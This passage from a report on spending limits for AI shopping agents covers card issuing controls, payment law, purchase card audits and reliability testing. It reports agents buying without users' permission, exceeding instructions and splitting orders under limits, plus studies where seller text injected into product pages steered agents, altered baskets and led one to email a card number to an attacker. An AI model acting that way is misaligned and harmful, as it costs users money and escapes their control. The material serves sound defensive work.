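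It also needs to find out from its processor which network stand-in rules apply to its cards' BIN, whether those rules can decline every online purchase, and whether the issuer shares limits for individual cards with the network. Answers about the processor's own outages don't cover cases where the network stands in.

### What to test and watch

A useful test needs a purchase that passes the stored limits but that the server would refuse, such as 90 dollars at the wrong shop. A 150-dollar charge would fail in any case, so it would reveal nothing about the timeout setting. With declining as the default, a business using Stripe should see these results in its test environment:

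| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The server is off, and the wrong shop charges 90 dollars | Stripe declines, with the reason `webhook_timeout` |
| The server sends a reply Stripe can't process, and the wrong shop charges 90 dollars | Stripe declines, with the reason `webhook_error` |
| The server is off, and a shop charges 150 dollars | Stripe declines, with the reason `spending_controls` |

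The business should repeat the first two tests whenever it changes the server. Lithic says faulty updates cause most outages, and recommends routing only a small share of requests to a new version at first. It also advises customers to send heavy test traffic directly to their own servers, because its test environment accepts only one simulated purchase per second.

In live use, the business should monitor the reason for each decision as well as whether Stripe approved the charge. Stripe warns that an approved purchase can have the reason `webhook_error`, which means the fallback approved it and the server's checks had no effect.

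A `network_fallback` approval needs a faster response, because Stripe hasn't held any money for it. The monitoring program can subtract the amount from the agent's budget and send the card service a request to freeze the card. Freezing won't stop the merchant from capturing that payment, but it can stop the agent from spending the same money again once Stripe is back.

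## What can go wrong within the limits?

A limit caps how much an agent can lose, but it doesn't make the agent buy the right thing. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The agent can accept a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without exceeding the budget. If it books the wrong dates, the person could lose almost $3,000 even though every limit worked.

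### Purchases the user didn't want

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested how readily sixteen language models buy things without asking. They gave each model a shopper's history, a request, a product and a maximum price for automatic purchases. They changed one detail at a time, such as the price or the return policy, and recorded whether the model went ahead.

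Unless the instructions told them to be cautious, the models bought 91 to 99 percent of the time when the price was between 12 and 90 percent of the maximum, and the exact price made little difference. When the price was 120 percent of the maximum, they bought only 0.4 percent of the time. The maximum was only in the prompt, and nobody was trying to trick the models into ignoring it.

A card limit set at the same amount would have stopped very few of the unwanted purchases, because most of them cost less. The models bought the product 89 percent of the time even when they had information that it was a poor match for the shopper's taste. Under the most permissive instructions, they held back from only 17 percent of final-sale clothing and 10 percent of nonrefundable hotel bookings. An issuer doesn't see a shop's return policy, so it can't decline a purchase for being final.

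People differ on which purchases are unwanted. In one study, fifteen people, including two who co-wrote it, played the shopper and marked how far they would let the agent go. Even for a well-matched, returnable item at a normal price, 37 of 63 answers ruled out an automatic purchase. When a person hadn't allowed an automatic purchase, the models bought anyway 39 to 87 percent of the time. Adding that person's rules to the prompt reduced this to between 11 and 48 percent. These rates are rough because the fifteen people often disagreed with each other.

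A lower limit reduces the most a mistake can cost. If a business expects to pay 150 dollars for shoes but gives the agent a 500-dollar card, the wrong pair could cost 500. With a 150-dollar limit, the agent could still buy the wrong pair for 140, but it couldn't spend more than 150. Since the models mostly ignored price below the maximum, a business should base the limit on the expected price rather than the most it could afford.

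Shimizu and colleagues also had a second, cheaper model check whether the product information answered the shopper's main concern. In their test, the check stopped every purchase made on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instructions, it asked the user to confirm 181 times, compared with 657 if the agent had always asked. They haven't tried it on real shop pages. A card service like the one described earlier could run this check before it issues a card.

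### A 30,000-dollar speaking slot

Sebastian Heyneman, who founded a startup in San Francisco, asked an agent to find him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which cites the New York Times. The founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

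CBS News doesn't report that the agent charged a card. A card with a $500 limit would have declined the fee, but the agent could still have accepted the slot and left Heyneman with an invoice. A business therefore also needs to control what its agent can agree to, for example by having a person approve any contract or booking that the business would pay for later.

### Text that steers the agent

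An agent chooses products partly by reading their sellers' descriptions. In an early test of AP2, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (*Whispers of Wealth*, 2026) hid instructions in a basketball shoe's description. The agent ranked that shoe first in all ten trials. The test used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and a single shopping request, so it is mainly of historical interest.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on AP2's own sample software. They added text from a dishonest seller and tried three kinds of manipulation:

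- An instruction to look up another customer's payment methods succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts. It revealed a short description of the card, such as its last four digits, but not a number that a thief could use.
- An instruction to alter the basket succeeded in 28 of 50.
- A false claim about the products, with no instruction in it, led the agent to recommend a more expensive product in 66 of 90.

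The sample agents used small Gemini Flash-Lite models. The researchers also reworded the first two attacks, which originally succeeded only 32 and 14 percent of the time, until they worked better. The resulting rates show what a persistent attacker could achieve against a weak model, not what a typical shopper should expect.

The false claim worked on larger models too. It succeeded 23 to 73 percent of the time across seventeen Google models, 41 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Paying for a more capable model didn't reliably help, since Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the claim 67 percent of the time.

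How the text reached the agent also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same claim in all twelve trials when it was on a web page the assistant read. A page without the claim never changed the assistant's recommendation.

AP2's signatures don't prevent this, because the agent makes its choice before anyone signs the purchase. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) cataloged 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them high-risk. The researchers built their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. The AP2 experiments therefore show that manipulation is possible, but not how often it happens to real customers.

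### Which limits stop the manipulation?

Louck and colleagues also used results from 27 models to check which successful manipulations two AP2 limits would have blocked: a list of permitted payees and a maximum amount. The last column of the table gives the nearest card equivalent, which they didn't test.

| What the seller's text achieved | Cases | Effect of AP2's limits | Nearest card limit |
|---|---|---|---|
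| The payment went to a different payee | 634 | The payee list blocked all of them | Merchant lock |
| The seller charged more than the displayed price | 534 | A maximum equal to that price blocked all of them | All-time limit for the exact price |
| The basket contained an extra item, but the total was unchanged | 597 | The maximum amount blocked none of them | None |
| The agent chose a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum blocked all of them, but a generous budget didn't | All-time limit close to the expected price |

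In the overcharging cases, the seller displayed a price of $349 and charged $401.35. A card limited to $349 would decline that charge, while a card with $500 left for the month would accept it, and the cardholder would overpay by $52.35. A merchant lock wouldn't stop the overcharge if the dishonest seller were the permitted merchant.

To catch the switch to a more expensive product, the researchers proposed asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest match. This rule caught all 68 manipulated purchases in their test. It also interrupted 16 of 24 legitimate purchases, all where the user hadn't stated a budget.

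Stating a budget removes those interruptions, but it also weakens the protection. If a user allows 150 dollars, a switch from a 90-dollar pair of shoes to a 140-dollar pair won't trigger the rule. A card limit of 95 dollars would reduce the possible overspending from 60 dollars to 5, but to set that limit, someone has to know that a suitable pair costs 90.

### Sellers in a simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants and building contractors. They let one business at a time use fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the dishonest business when it used hidden instructions. These models are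 now old, so the comparison is little help in choosing one today.

Sellers could also exploit the shopping agents without lying. The agents accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never chose the third, so a seller could gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. Issuer limits address this only by capping the price of the offer the agent accepts. A business could have its card service wait to allow a payment until the agent has submitted three quotes.

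Other tactics use only true statements. *CAVEAT*, a benchmark for shopping agents, covers tactics such as drip pricing, in which a shop reveals fees gradually during checkout. A card limited to the advertised total would decline the higher final charge.

### Gift cards and goods that are easy to resell

A merchant lock restricts where a card works, but not what the agent buys there. Suppose an agent's card works only at one supermarket and has a limit of 500 dollars a month. If instructions on a malicious web page lead the agent to buy a 500-dollar gift card and pass on the code, the issuer sees an allowed amount at an allowed merchant. Whoever has the code can then spend the money without any of the card's limits.

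The merchant lock doesn't reduce this loss if the merchant sells gift cards, but an amount limit does. If the weekly order costs about 80 dollars, limiting the card to 80 dollars cuts the worst-case loss by 84 percent. An AP2 mandate that lists the permitted groceries could prevent the gift card purchase, but only if the shop checks the mandate.

Phones and game consoles pose a similar risk because they are easy to resell. However, the thief needs a delivery address for them, unlike for a gift card code, so a shop account that delivers only to the company's office gives some protection.

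None of the experiments above measured how often agents buy gift cards for an attacker. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns shoppers about a related scam, in which a seller accepts only gift cards, wire transfers, cryptocurrency or payment apps, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers*. An agent with another way to pay could get around a card's limits by following such a seller's instructions.

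### Many small purchases

An agent can also lose 500 dollars through 250 purchases of 2 dollars each, which a person checking the statement may overlook.

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured how well software detects such patterns. They simulated agents' payments using data from x402, a protocol for paying online services per request. They tested a detector from their own company, Gordon AI, which they had adjusted using only normal activity. It wrongly flagged 6.5 percent of normal sessions.

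The detector flagged 90 percent of the sessions in which an agent exceeded its limit, but only 53 percent of those in which it split its spending to stay under a limit. When a genuine seller overcharged by 15 to 70 percent, the detector flagged only 3 percent of sessions, because honest prices varied by similar amounts. Each result comes from about 30 sessions, so the 53 percent could be off by 19 percentage points.

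Having a person check each payment wouldn't be practical in this market. The median payment was 0.7 cents, and the researchers put the cost of one review at about a dollar, 143 times as much. Card purchases are usually much larger, so reviewing them can be more practical.

A cumulative limit works without detecting a pattern in the agent's purchases. If an agent gets stuck in a loop and makes a 2-dollar purchase every minute, a per-authorization limit of 100 dollars lets it spend 2,880 dollars in a day. A monthly cap of 500 dollars cuts that by 83 percent, and a limit of ten purchases a day cuts it to 20 dollars, a reduction of more than 99 percent.

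The cap also blocks useful purchases once the money is gone. *APEX* (2026) tested a budget, enforced by software rather than a card issuer, for agents that buy access to online services. The budget reduced total spending by 27.3 percent, or 150 dollars, but only 52.8 percent of requests succeeded because the rest would have exceeded it. An agent stuck in a loop early in the month could likewise use up money the business needs for a later purchase.

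### Card numbers that leak from the agent

An agent that types a card number into a checkout page has to read the number first. Mercury tells customers that once the agent retrieves the card details, they are stored wherever the agent runs, including on the AI company's platform. They can leak from there in several ways.

The agent may send the card number to an attacker. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a controlled test in which an attacker's text led an agent using Gemini 3 Pro to email him a saved card number and billing address. The agent then completed the user's original task, so its answer could have looked normal. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

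The agent may also repeat the card number by accident. Text it has read stays in its context, the material the model can draw on for its next answer. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that read passwords and keys and later copied them into new documents and emails. Agents that share a workspace can also expose each other's secrets.

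Logs are another risk. According to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), the CoralOS platform recorded agents' access secrets in its logs by default, and the researchers used one to take over an agent's session. Those secrets weren't card numbers, but a log of everything an agent types would include the card number.

### What a thief can do with each card

Suppose an agent needs to make one $140 purchase. The table compares the most a thief could then spend on each of three cards. The single-use card has an all-time limit of $150, and the other two each have a limit of $500 a month.

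| Card | Stolen before the agent pays | Stolen after the agent pays | Extra loss if the card stays open next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use | 150 dollars at any merchant | Nothing | Nothing |
| Merchant-locked | 500 dollars at that merchant | 360 dollars at that merchant | 500 dollars at that merchant |
| Open | 500 dollars at any merchant | 360 dollars at any merchant | 500 dollars at any merchant |

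These figures leave out over-captures, force captures and delays in updating totals. Before the agent pays, the single-use card reduces the possible theft by 70 percent compared with the open card. After the payment, it blocks any new purchase, which makes it the best choice against card numbers that leak from old logs, but it still needs the amount limit.

A merchant lock can make a stolen card number much less useful, though it doesn't reduce the amount that can be spent. A thief gains little from a card that only pays for a company's web hosting, and much more from one that works at a supermarket selling gift cards.

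If a thief uses a single-use card before the agent does, the agent's payment fails. That could alert the business to the theft, unless the agent requests another card. The card service should therefore notify a person when a card has paid for something the agent didn't report buying.

### Who pays for a loss inside the limit?

Mercury holds a business responsible for its agent's purchases, but if a "genuine outside party (not your own agent)" steals the card details, the business can use Mercury's normal fraud process.

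A malicious page could trick the agent into revealing the card number, and if a thief then spends 150 dollars, the business can report a theft. The same page could instead trick the agent into spending 150 dollars on worthless goods. In that case the agent made the purchase itself, and Mercury's article doesn't explain whether the deception would change how the purchase is treated. The business can still use the ordinary dispute process, for example if the goods never arrive.

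US consumers have different rights depending on how they pay, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. For transfers from a bank account, including debit card payments, Regulation E presumes that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. A consumer who stops trusting an agent should tell the bank as well as disconnect the agent, because the bank may not be responsible for payments made before it learns that the agent is no longer authorized.

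Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But consumers can dispute charges for goods that they don't accept or that the seller doesn't deliver as agreed, and the merchant usually bears that loss. Someone whose agent orders the wrong shoes may therefore be more likely to get the money back with a credit card than with a debit card.

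Businesses can't rely on Regulation E, which protects only consumer accounts. If a business's agent can also send wires, the bank can generally hold the business responsible for an unauthorized wire, as long as the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

US law is less settled on whether the company that provides the agent has to compensate the user. Mondaq reports that Visa requires these companies to register, verify the user's instructions, keep records and enforce controls that match what the user allowed. Visa's developer guides left unclear whether providers had to enforce the user's limits. Even if a provider follows Visa's rules, the user can still claim that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority.

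Some companies have addressed who pays when an agent makes a mistake. According to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, Target treats purchases by an authorized Gemini agent as authorized by the customer, although the customer can still return the goods under Target's normal policy. American Express has promised to cover eligible customers for errors by certain AI agents, and Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* describes it as the only credit card provider that offers this. Bank of America, Capital One and ING have warned that consumers may have to pay when an agent misunderstands them, according to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*.

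Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the payment provider. The provider normally has to refund an unauthorized payment, but a customer who was grossly negligent with the card details can lose that protection. Both laws predate AI shopping agents, and it is unsettled whether letting an agent shop counts as consent to everything it buys, and whether giving it a card number could count as gross negligence.

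## How reliable is enforcement, and how could it be measured?

Stripe, Mercury, Cross River, Visa and Mastercard describe what their controls should do, but the documents discussed so far don't give the share of forbidden charges that get through. Stripe lists 20 reasons for approving or declining a purchase without saying how often each applies. It also doesn't report how often out-of-date running totals let purchases exceed a limit. Another issuer may publish such figures, but a business can't use these documents to compare how reliably the five companies enforce their controls.

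The closest public evidence comes from audits of US government purchase cards, which are bank-issued cards that federal employees use for small purchases. Like agents' cards, they have a maximum amount for a single purchase and a list of blocked merchant categories.

### Blocks that didn't block

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General examined 69 of the agency's card purchases from fiscal 2017 and found that 20 were from merchants in categories the agency had blocked (*EPA's Purchase Card and Convenience Check Program Controls Are Not Effective*, 2018). The bank should have declined all 20. The office had found the same problem in an earlier review of 18 purchases (*Risk for EPA's Fiscal Year 2016 Purchase Card and Convenience Check Program*, 2017).

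The 29 percent figure (20 out of 69) doesn't measure how often the blocks failed. The auditors chose the purchases with software that looked for signs of risk, including prohibited categories, and they saw only purchases that went through. The same 20 purchases could have come from 2,000 attempts at blocked merchants, a failure rate of 1 percent, or from 25 attempts, a failure rate of 80 percent.

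The US Government Accountability Office's *Purchase Card Audit Guide* distinguishes random sampling, which auditors use to estimate how well a control works, from searching the data for suspicious purchases, which they use to find examples. The EPA's 20 purchases are examples, so they show that a category block can fail repeatedly but not how often it fails.

The EPA auditors' findings don't explain why the blocks failed. The bank's system may have missed the purchases, the agency may have left the block off some cards, or the merchants may have had the wrong codes. GSA, which runs the federal card program, has collected recommendations to the Interior Department that include checking that merchants' codes are accurate and that the restrictions are on the card accounts.

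The Congressional Research Service's *Misuse of Government Purchase Cards* (2019) also calls category blocking inconsistent, but it cites the same 20 EPA purchases as its example, so it doesn't add a second case.

Inspectors general at 20 agencies tested 1,255 high-risk purchases from fiscal 2017 and found that 501 broke the rules, according to the *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018), published by their joint council, CIGIE. That is 40 percent, although the Congressional Research Service puts the share at nearly 51 percent. Nearly 8 percent of the high-risk purchases broke rules about prohibited or questionable merchants, and about 8.6 percent involved activity on closed accounts. These are shares of high-risk purchases only, so they don't measure how often controls fail overall.

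### Purchases split to stay under a limit

The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) describes a National Archives cardholder with a limit of $5,000 per purchase who paid a merchant $5,794.71 for a single truck shipment. The cardholder made two charges, $3,209.77 and $2,584.94, one minute apart. Each charge was within the limit, so the bank had no reason to decline either.

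Such splits are common where auditors look for them. At one Department of Veterans Affairs medical center, 37 of 130 sampled purchases were splits, 23 to avoid a $3,000 limit and 14 to avoid a $2,500 limit, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Another issue describes a search of the department's records that flagged some 226,000 potential splits worth more than $560 million. The Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) shows that city auditors still find them.

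If the issuer declines a $150 order, an agent may try two orders of $75 without meaning to evade the limit. A business can look for such splits by adding up each card's daily purchases at each merchant and comparing the total with the per-authorization limit. A person has to check the results, because some apparent splits are legitimate separate purchases. Auditors at the US Chemical Safety Board suspected that two purchases were a split, but cleared them because each paid for a different employee's training, according to FEDweek's *Purchase Card Program Gets Positive Review*.

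### How much of this applies to agents?

Many of the failures in these audits concern paperwork. In 2008, GAO estimated that nearly 41 percent of federal card purchases lacked proof of proper authorization, independent receipt, or both. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*, a later review of small purchases, found incomplete approval records for 22 percent of them but little evidence of potential fraud. At the EPA, the most common fault was late supervisor approval in the agency's software. These findings do not show whether the bank applied a limit.

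Human cardholders also differ from agents. A federal employee who misuses a card can lose their job. The EPA's 1,145 cardholders and check writers averaged about 71 card purchases each in fiscal 2017, while an agent could make that many in an hour.

Mistakes by the people who manage cards probably carry over better to agents, because people set up agents' cards too. National Archives employees who wanted to buy from a category outside the standard list asked for an exception. In 19 of 24 cases, the responsible office granted it without enough information to justify it, and each exception stayed open until someone removed it. At one office of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), cardholders' cards still worked after their last day of employment, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Office of Intergovernmental and External Affairs Purchase Card Program*. The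 equivalents for an agent would be a category that someone allowed for one errand and forgot to remove, or a card still open after the agent's task ended.

### Does a card limit count as a protection layer?

Chemical engineers also have to decide how far to trust a safeguard they rarely see fail. Many use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one accident scenario, estimates how often its cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), says the analyst also weighs how severe the accident would be.

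Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once in ten years, and two safeguards each have a PFD of 0.1. The accident then happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

That multiplication is valid only if each safeguard is an independent protection layer. To qualify, a safeguard must at minimum be effective, independent and auditable, according to Primatech, a process-safety firm. Analysts usually also expect a PFD of 0.1 or lower, meaning it fails at most once in ten demands.

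A safeguard can qualify in one scenario and not in another, so no single certification of a card limit can cover every purpose. The table assumes a limit of $100 per authorization.

| What goes wrong | Is the limit effective? | Is it independent of the cause? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads a price and tries to pay $150 | Yes | Yes, if the agent has only the card number | Yes, if the business can audit it |
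| A hijacked agent with an issuing key tries to pay $150 | Only until the agent raises it | No | No |
| The agent splits a $150 order in two | No | Yes | No |
| The agent buys the wrong item for $75 | No | Yes | No |
| A shop gets approval for $75 and captures $120 | No | Yes | No |

Auditors need records of the attempts a limit stopped as well as those it missed. Stripe gives a reason for most decisions, but it warns that some declined purchases leave no notice and no record in its dashboard or API. A business that counts only Stripe's records may therefore undercount how often its limits were tested. Auditors also need to know when accounts closed. The bank that served the National Archives didn't record this, so in seven cases the auditors couldn't be certain that a purchase came before the closure.

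A PFD has to cover everything that could stop the safeguard from working. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) gives the example of a pressure relief valve with a second valve next to it that workers can close. Several companies found that the relief valve itself failed in 0.1 to 2 percent of demands, but that someone had left the second valve closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even when it was tagged as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1 until a site proves through independent audits that its workers rarely make this mistake, or installs something more reliable.

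A card limit may well have the same weakness. The processor probably compares a $150 charge with a $100 limit almost flawlessly, but the limit still fails if someone enters $1,000 instead of $100 or gives the agent the wrong key. A cautious business could follow the committee and assume a PFD of 0.1 for its own limits until its records support a lower figure.

Those records have to include failures that did no harm. Bridges and colleagues complain that plant staff often leave out faults they found and fixed in time. They would expect 20 to 100 reported near misses for each loss, but put the industry's actual figure at about 2. For a business using agents, a card that turns out to have no limit is a failure even if the agent never overspent.

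### When the agent tries all day

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) works best for safeguards that rarely have to act. If a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 faces dangerous pressure once in ten years, it fails to open once in 1,000 years on average. But an agent stuck in a loop could attempt a forbidden purchase 50 times a day. If its card limit missed 1 percent of attempts at random, one purchase would get through every two days on average.

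A card limit probably works consistently until someone changes a setting or a system breaks, and then every payment it should block may go through until someone fixes it. So it is more useful to measure how often the limit stops working and how long it stays broken than to measure its average failure rate.

Suppose a limit stops working twice a year, for eight hours each time. That is 16 of the year's 8,760 hours, so a single attempt at a random moment has a 0.18 percent chance of getting through, which would be a very good probability of failure on demand (PFD). But an agent that attempts a forbidden $150 purchase every half hour would make 32 purchases during the two failures, costing $4,800.

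IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses different measures of reliability depending on how often a safeguard is needed. It uses the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for safeguards that face no more than one demand a year, and the frequency of dangerous failures per hour for those that face more.

Regular testing limits how long a hidden failure lasts. Let λ be the number of hidden failures a year and T the time between tests, in years. A failure starts, on average, halfway between two tests, so if failures are rare the limit is broken for about this fraction of the time:

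λ × T / 2

If a limit has one hidden failure every two years, monthly tests leave it broken about 2 percent of the time, and daily tests about 0.07 percent. Testing doesn't make failures rarer, so a busy agent will still encounter each one, but daily tests reduce the longest time it can exploit a failure from a month to a day.

### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose each forbidden charge has the same chance p of getting through. The chance that n independent tests all end in a decline is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound. If p were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is about:

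3 / n

Thirty tests without a failure support a claim that the limit fails less than 10 percent of the time. Supporting a claim of less than 1 percent takes 300 such tests, and less than 0.1 percent takes 3,000.

One failure changes the numerator from 3 to about 4.7, so the bound after 300 tests rises to 1.6 percent. The business would then need about 475 tests in total, with no second failure, to get below 1 percent. If it fixes the cause, it can start a new count from zero for the repaired system, but it can't keep the old count and drop the failed test.

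The Chemical Safety Board's auditors examined 19 of 561 purchases and found them all proper. Even if they picked the 19 at random, up to about 15 percent of the board's purchases could have been improper. A report of no failures is even weaker evidence if it omits the number of checks. The EPA reported no purchase card violations from October 2025 to March 2026, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A separate letter from the same office, also titled *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), states that the inspector general had done no audit, assessment or review of the program in the fiscal year that ended just before that period.

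The bound also applies only to the kind of charge tested. If a business makes 300 attempts to pay $150 on a card with a $100 limit, it learns nothing about over-captures. If it divides 300 tests equally among five kinds of charge, each kind gets 60 tests, and the bound for each rises to 5 percent.

The tests must also be independent. A business that runs 100 tests on each of three afternoons has only three independent tests for any failure that lasts a whole afternoon. The exact bound for such failures is then 63 percent, which is nearly useless. Spreading the tests over weeks and different cards would be better.

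The same rule applies to failure rates over time, with days in place of tests. After 90 days of continuous monitoring without a failure, the limit could still be failing 3/90 times a day, or about 12 times a year. Supporting a claim of "less than once a year" takes three years without a failure. Monitoring more cards doesn't shorten that period for a failure that affects them all at once.

### Two limits on one processor

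If two limits each fail 1 percent of the time and are fully independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. But suppose 10 percent of each limit's failures come from a cause that disables both. Reliability engineers call this share β. With p for each limit's failure probability, the chance that both fail is about:

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Both limits would then fail together about once in 900 demands. The second limit makes a double failure only nine times rarer than a single one, instead of 100 times rarer, as it would be if the limits failed independently. The shared cause accounts for more than 90 percent of the double failures, so making either limit more reliable in other ways would hardly change the result. If half of the failures had a shared cause, both limits would fail together once in 200 demands.

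Nobody has published β for card limits, but a per-authorization limit and a monthly limit on the same Stripe card share several possible causes of failure. Stripe checks both, the same key can change both, neither applies to captures, and both can go unenforced if the network decides in Stripe's place. Whoever set one incorrectly may also have set the other.

Bridges and colleagues describe the same mistake in chemical plants. One of them has seen companies count a safety system with two sensors and two valves as two systems, because the arithmetic then gives a lower PFD. Both halves depend on the same controller, so the company has only one system. By that reasoning, two limits on one processor are one layer. Bridges and colleagues say that if the safeguards aren't independent, analysts can't use LOPA and need a method that models the shared causes, such as a fault tree.

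A business's own authorization server is somewhat more independent, since it runs separate code that the business can protect with separate keys. It still depends on Stripe to send it each charge for approval, so an outage at Stripe can remove both checks.

A person's approval can be a better second layer if it happens before the payment. In tests reported in the Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025), 37 percent of purchases had approval signatures dated after the purchase, too late to prevent it. Bridges and colleagues also don't let an analyst count the same work group twice in one scenario. If one administrator sets the card's limit and also approves purchases, a misunderstanding about the budget could make both the limit and the approval fail.

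### A test plan

A business can run most of these tests in Stripe's sandbox, which has tools to simulate a purchase, increase an authorization, or reverse all or part of one. The test card has a limit of $100 per authorization and $500 a month.

| Test | Expected result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of $100, $100.01 and $150 | Stripe approves the first and declines the others | Every attempt, in the business's own log |
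| A small charge from a blocked merchant category | Stripe declines | The category code in the request |
| Ten simultaneous requests for $100, with $400 already counted | One approval, if the total is up to date | The amount approved, and how long the total takes to catch up |
| An approval for $75, then a capture of $92 | The capture succeeds | How soon the business's monitoring reports the extra $17 |
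| An approval for $100, then an increase of $20 | Not documented | Whether the limit applies to the increase or to the new total |
| The business's server sends no reply, a late reply or an invalid one | Stripe follows the timeout setting | The decision and its reason |
| The agent's own credential tries to raise the limit, create a card or unfreeze one | Every attempt fails | The error message, or the change that went through |

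The tests should also include ordinary purchases that the card ought to allow, because otherwise a card that declines everything would pass most of the tests in the table.

The number of runs should depend on how much the result could vary. Repeating the $150 charge 300 times in a row adds little, because Stripe's comparison should return the same result each time. The business would learn more from a few runs each day and after every change to the settings. The result of the simultaneous requests depends on timing, so that test is worth running hundreds of times. If none of 300 bursts exceeds the monthly limit, the business can claim that fewer than 1 percent of such bursts would.

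If a test shows that the agent can raise its limit with its own credential even once, the design has failed, because the agent could do so again at any time. A failure rate therefore makes no sense for this test. The business should run it through every connection the agent has.

The purchase card audits suggest another check, which needs no simulated charges. A program with read-only access to card settings can compare every live card's limits with those the business intended. It should report missing limits, exceptions with no end date and cards whose task has ended. It can run daily, and because it checks every card, the business doesn't have to estimate from a sample.

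### What a sandbox can't show

A sandbox has no real merchants, and the tester chooses the merchant category and the size of each capture, so the results don't measure how often merchants have the wrong category or add a fee after approval. They also don't show what a card network would decide if Stripe stopped responding. Running totals may update faster in a quiet test environment than on a busy day, and the live cards may have different settings from the test cards.

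Small live tests can answer some of these questions. Suppose a card has a monthly limit of $10 and a per-authorization limit of $2, and Stripe has already counted $8 of spending. If the business then attempts ten $2 purchases in a burst, the test costs at most $20 and brings the total to at most $28, even if every purchase goes through. A run of declined charges can look like a thief testing a stolen card, so the business should arrange such tests with its issuer and a willing merchant.

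A business can't produce a network outage on demand, so it can only watch for charges that the network approved in Stripe's place. It may take years to see enough of them to estimate anything.

A processor is in a much better position. It handles purchases for all its customers, including the attempts it declines, and it knows which limits applied to each card at the time. For each quarter, it could publish:

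- how many charges should have failed a stored limit, and how many of those got through
- how many got through because of a late total, an outage or a fault in its own system
- how often captures took a card over its limit, and by how many dollars

A business that runs 300 tests without a failure can claim a failure rate below 1 percent. A processor with a million forbidden attempts in its records could measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, because it would have about 100 failures to count. Customers could ask for these figures before signing a contract.
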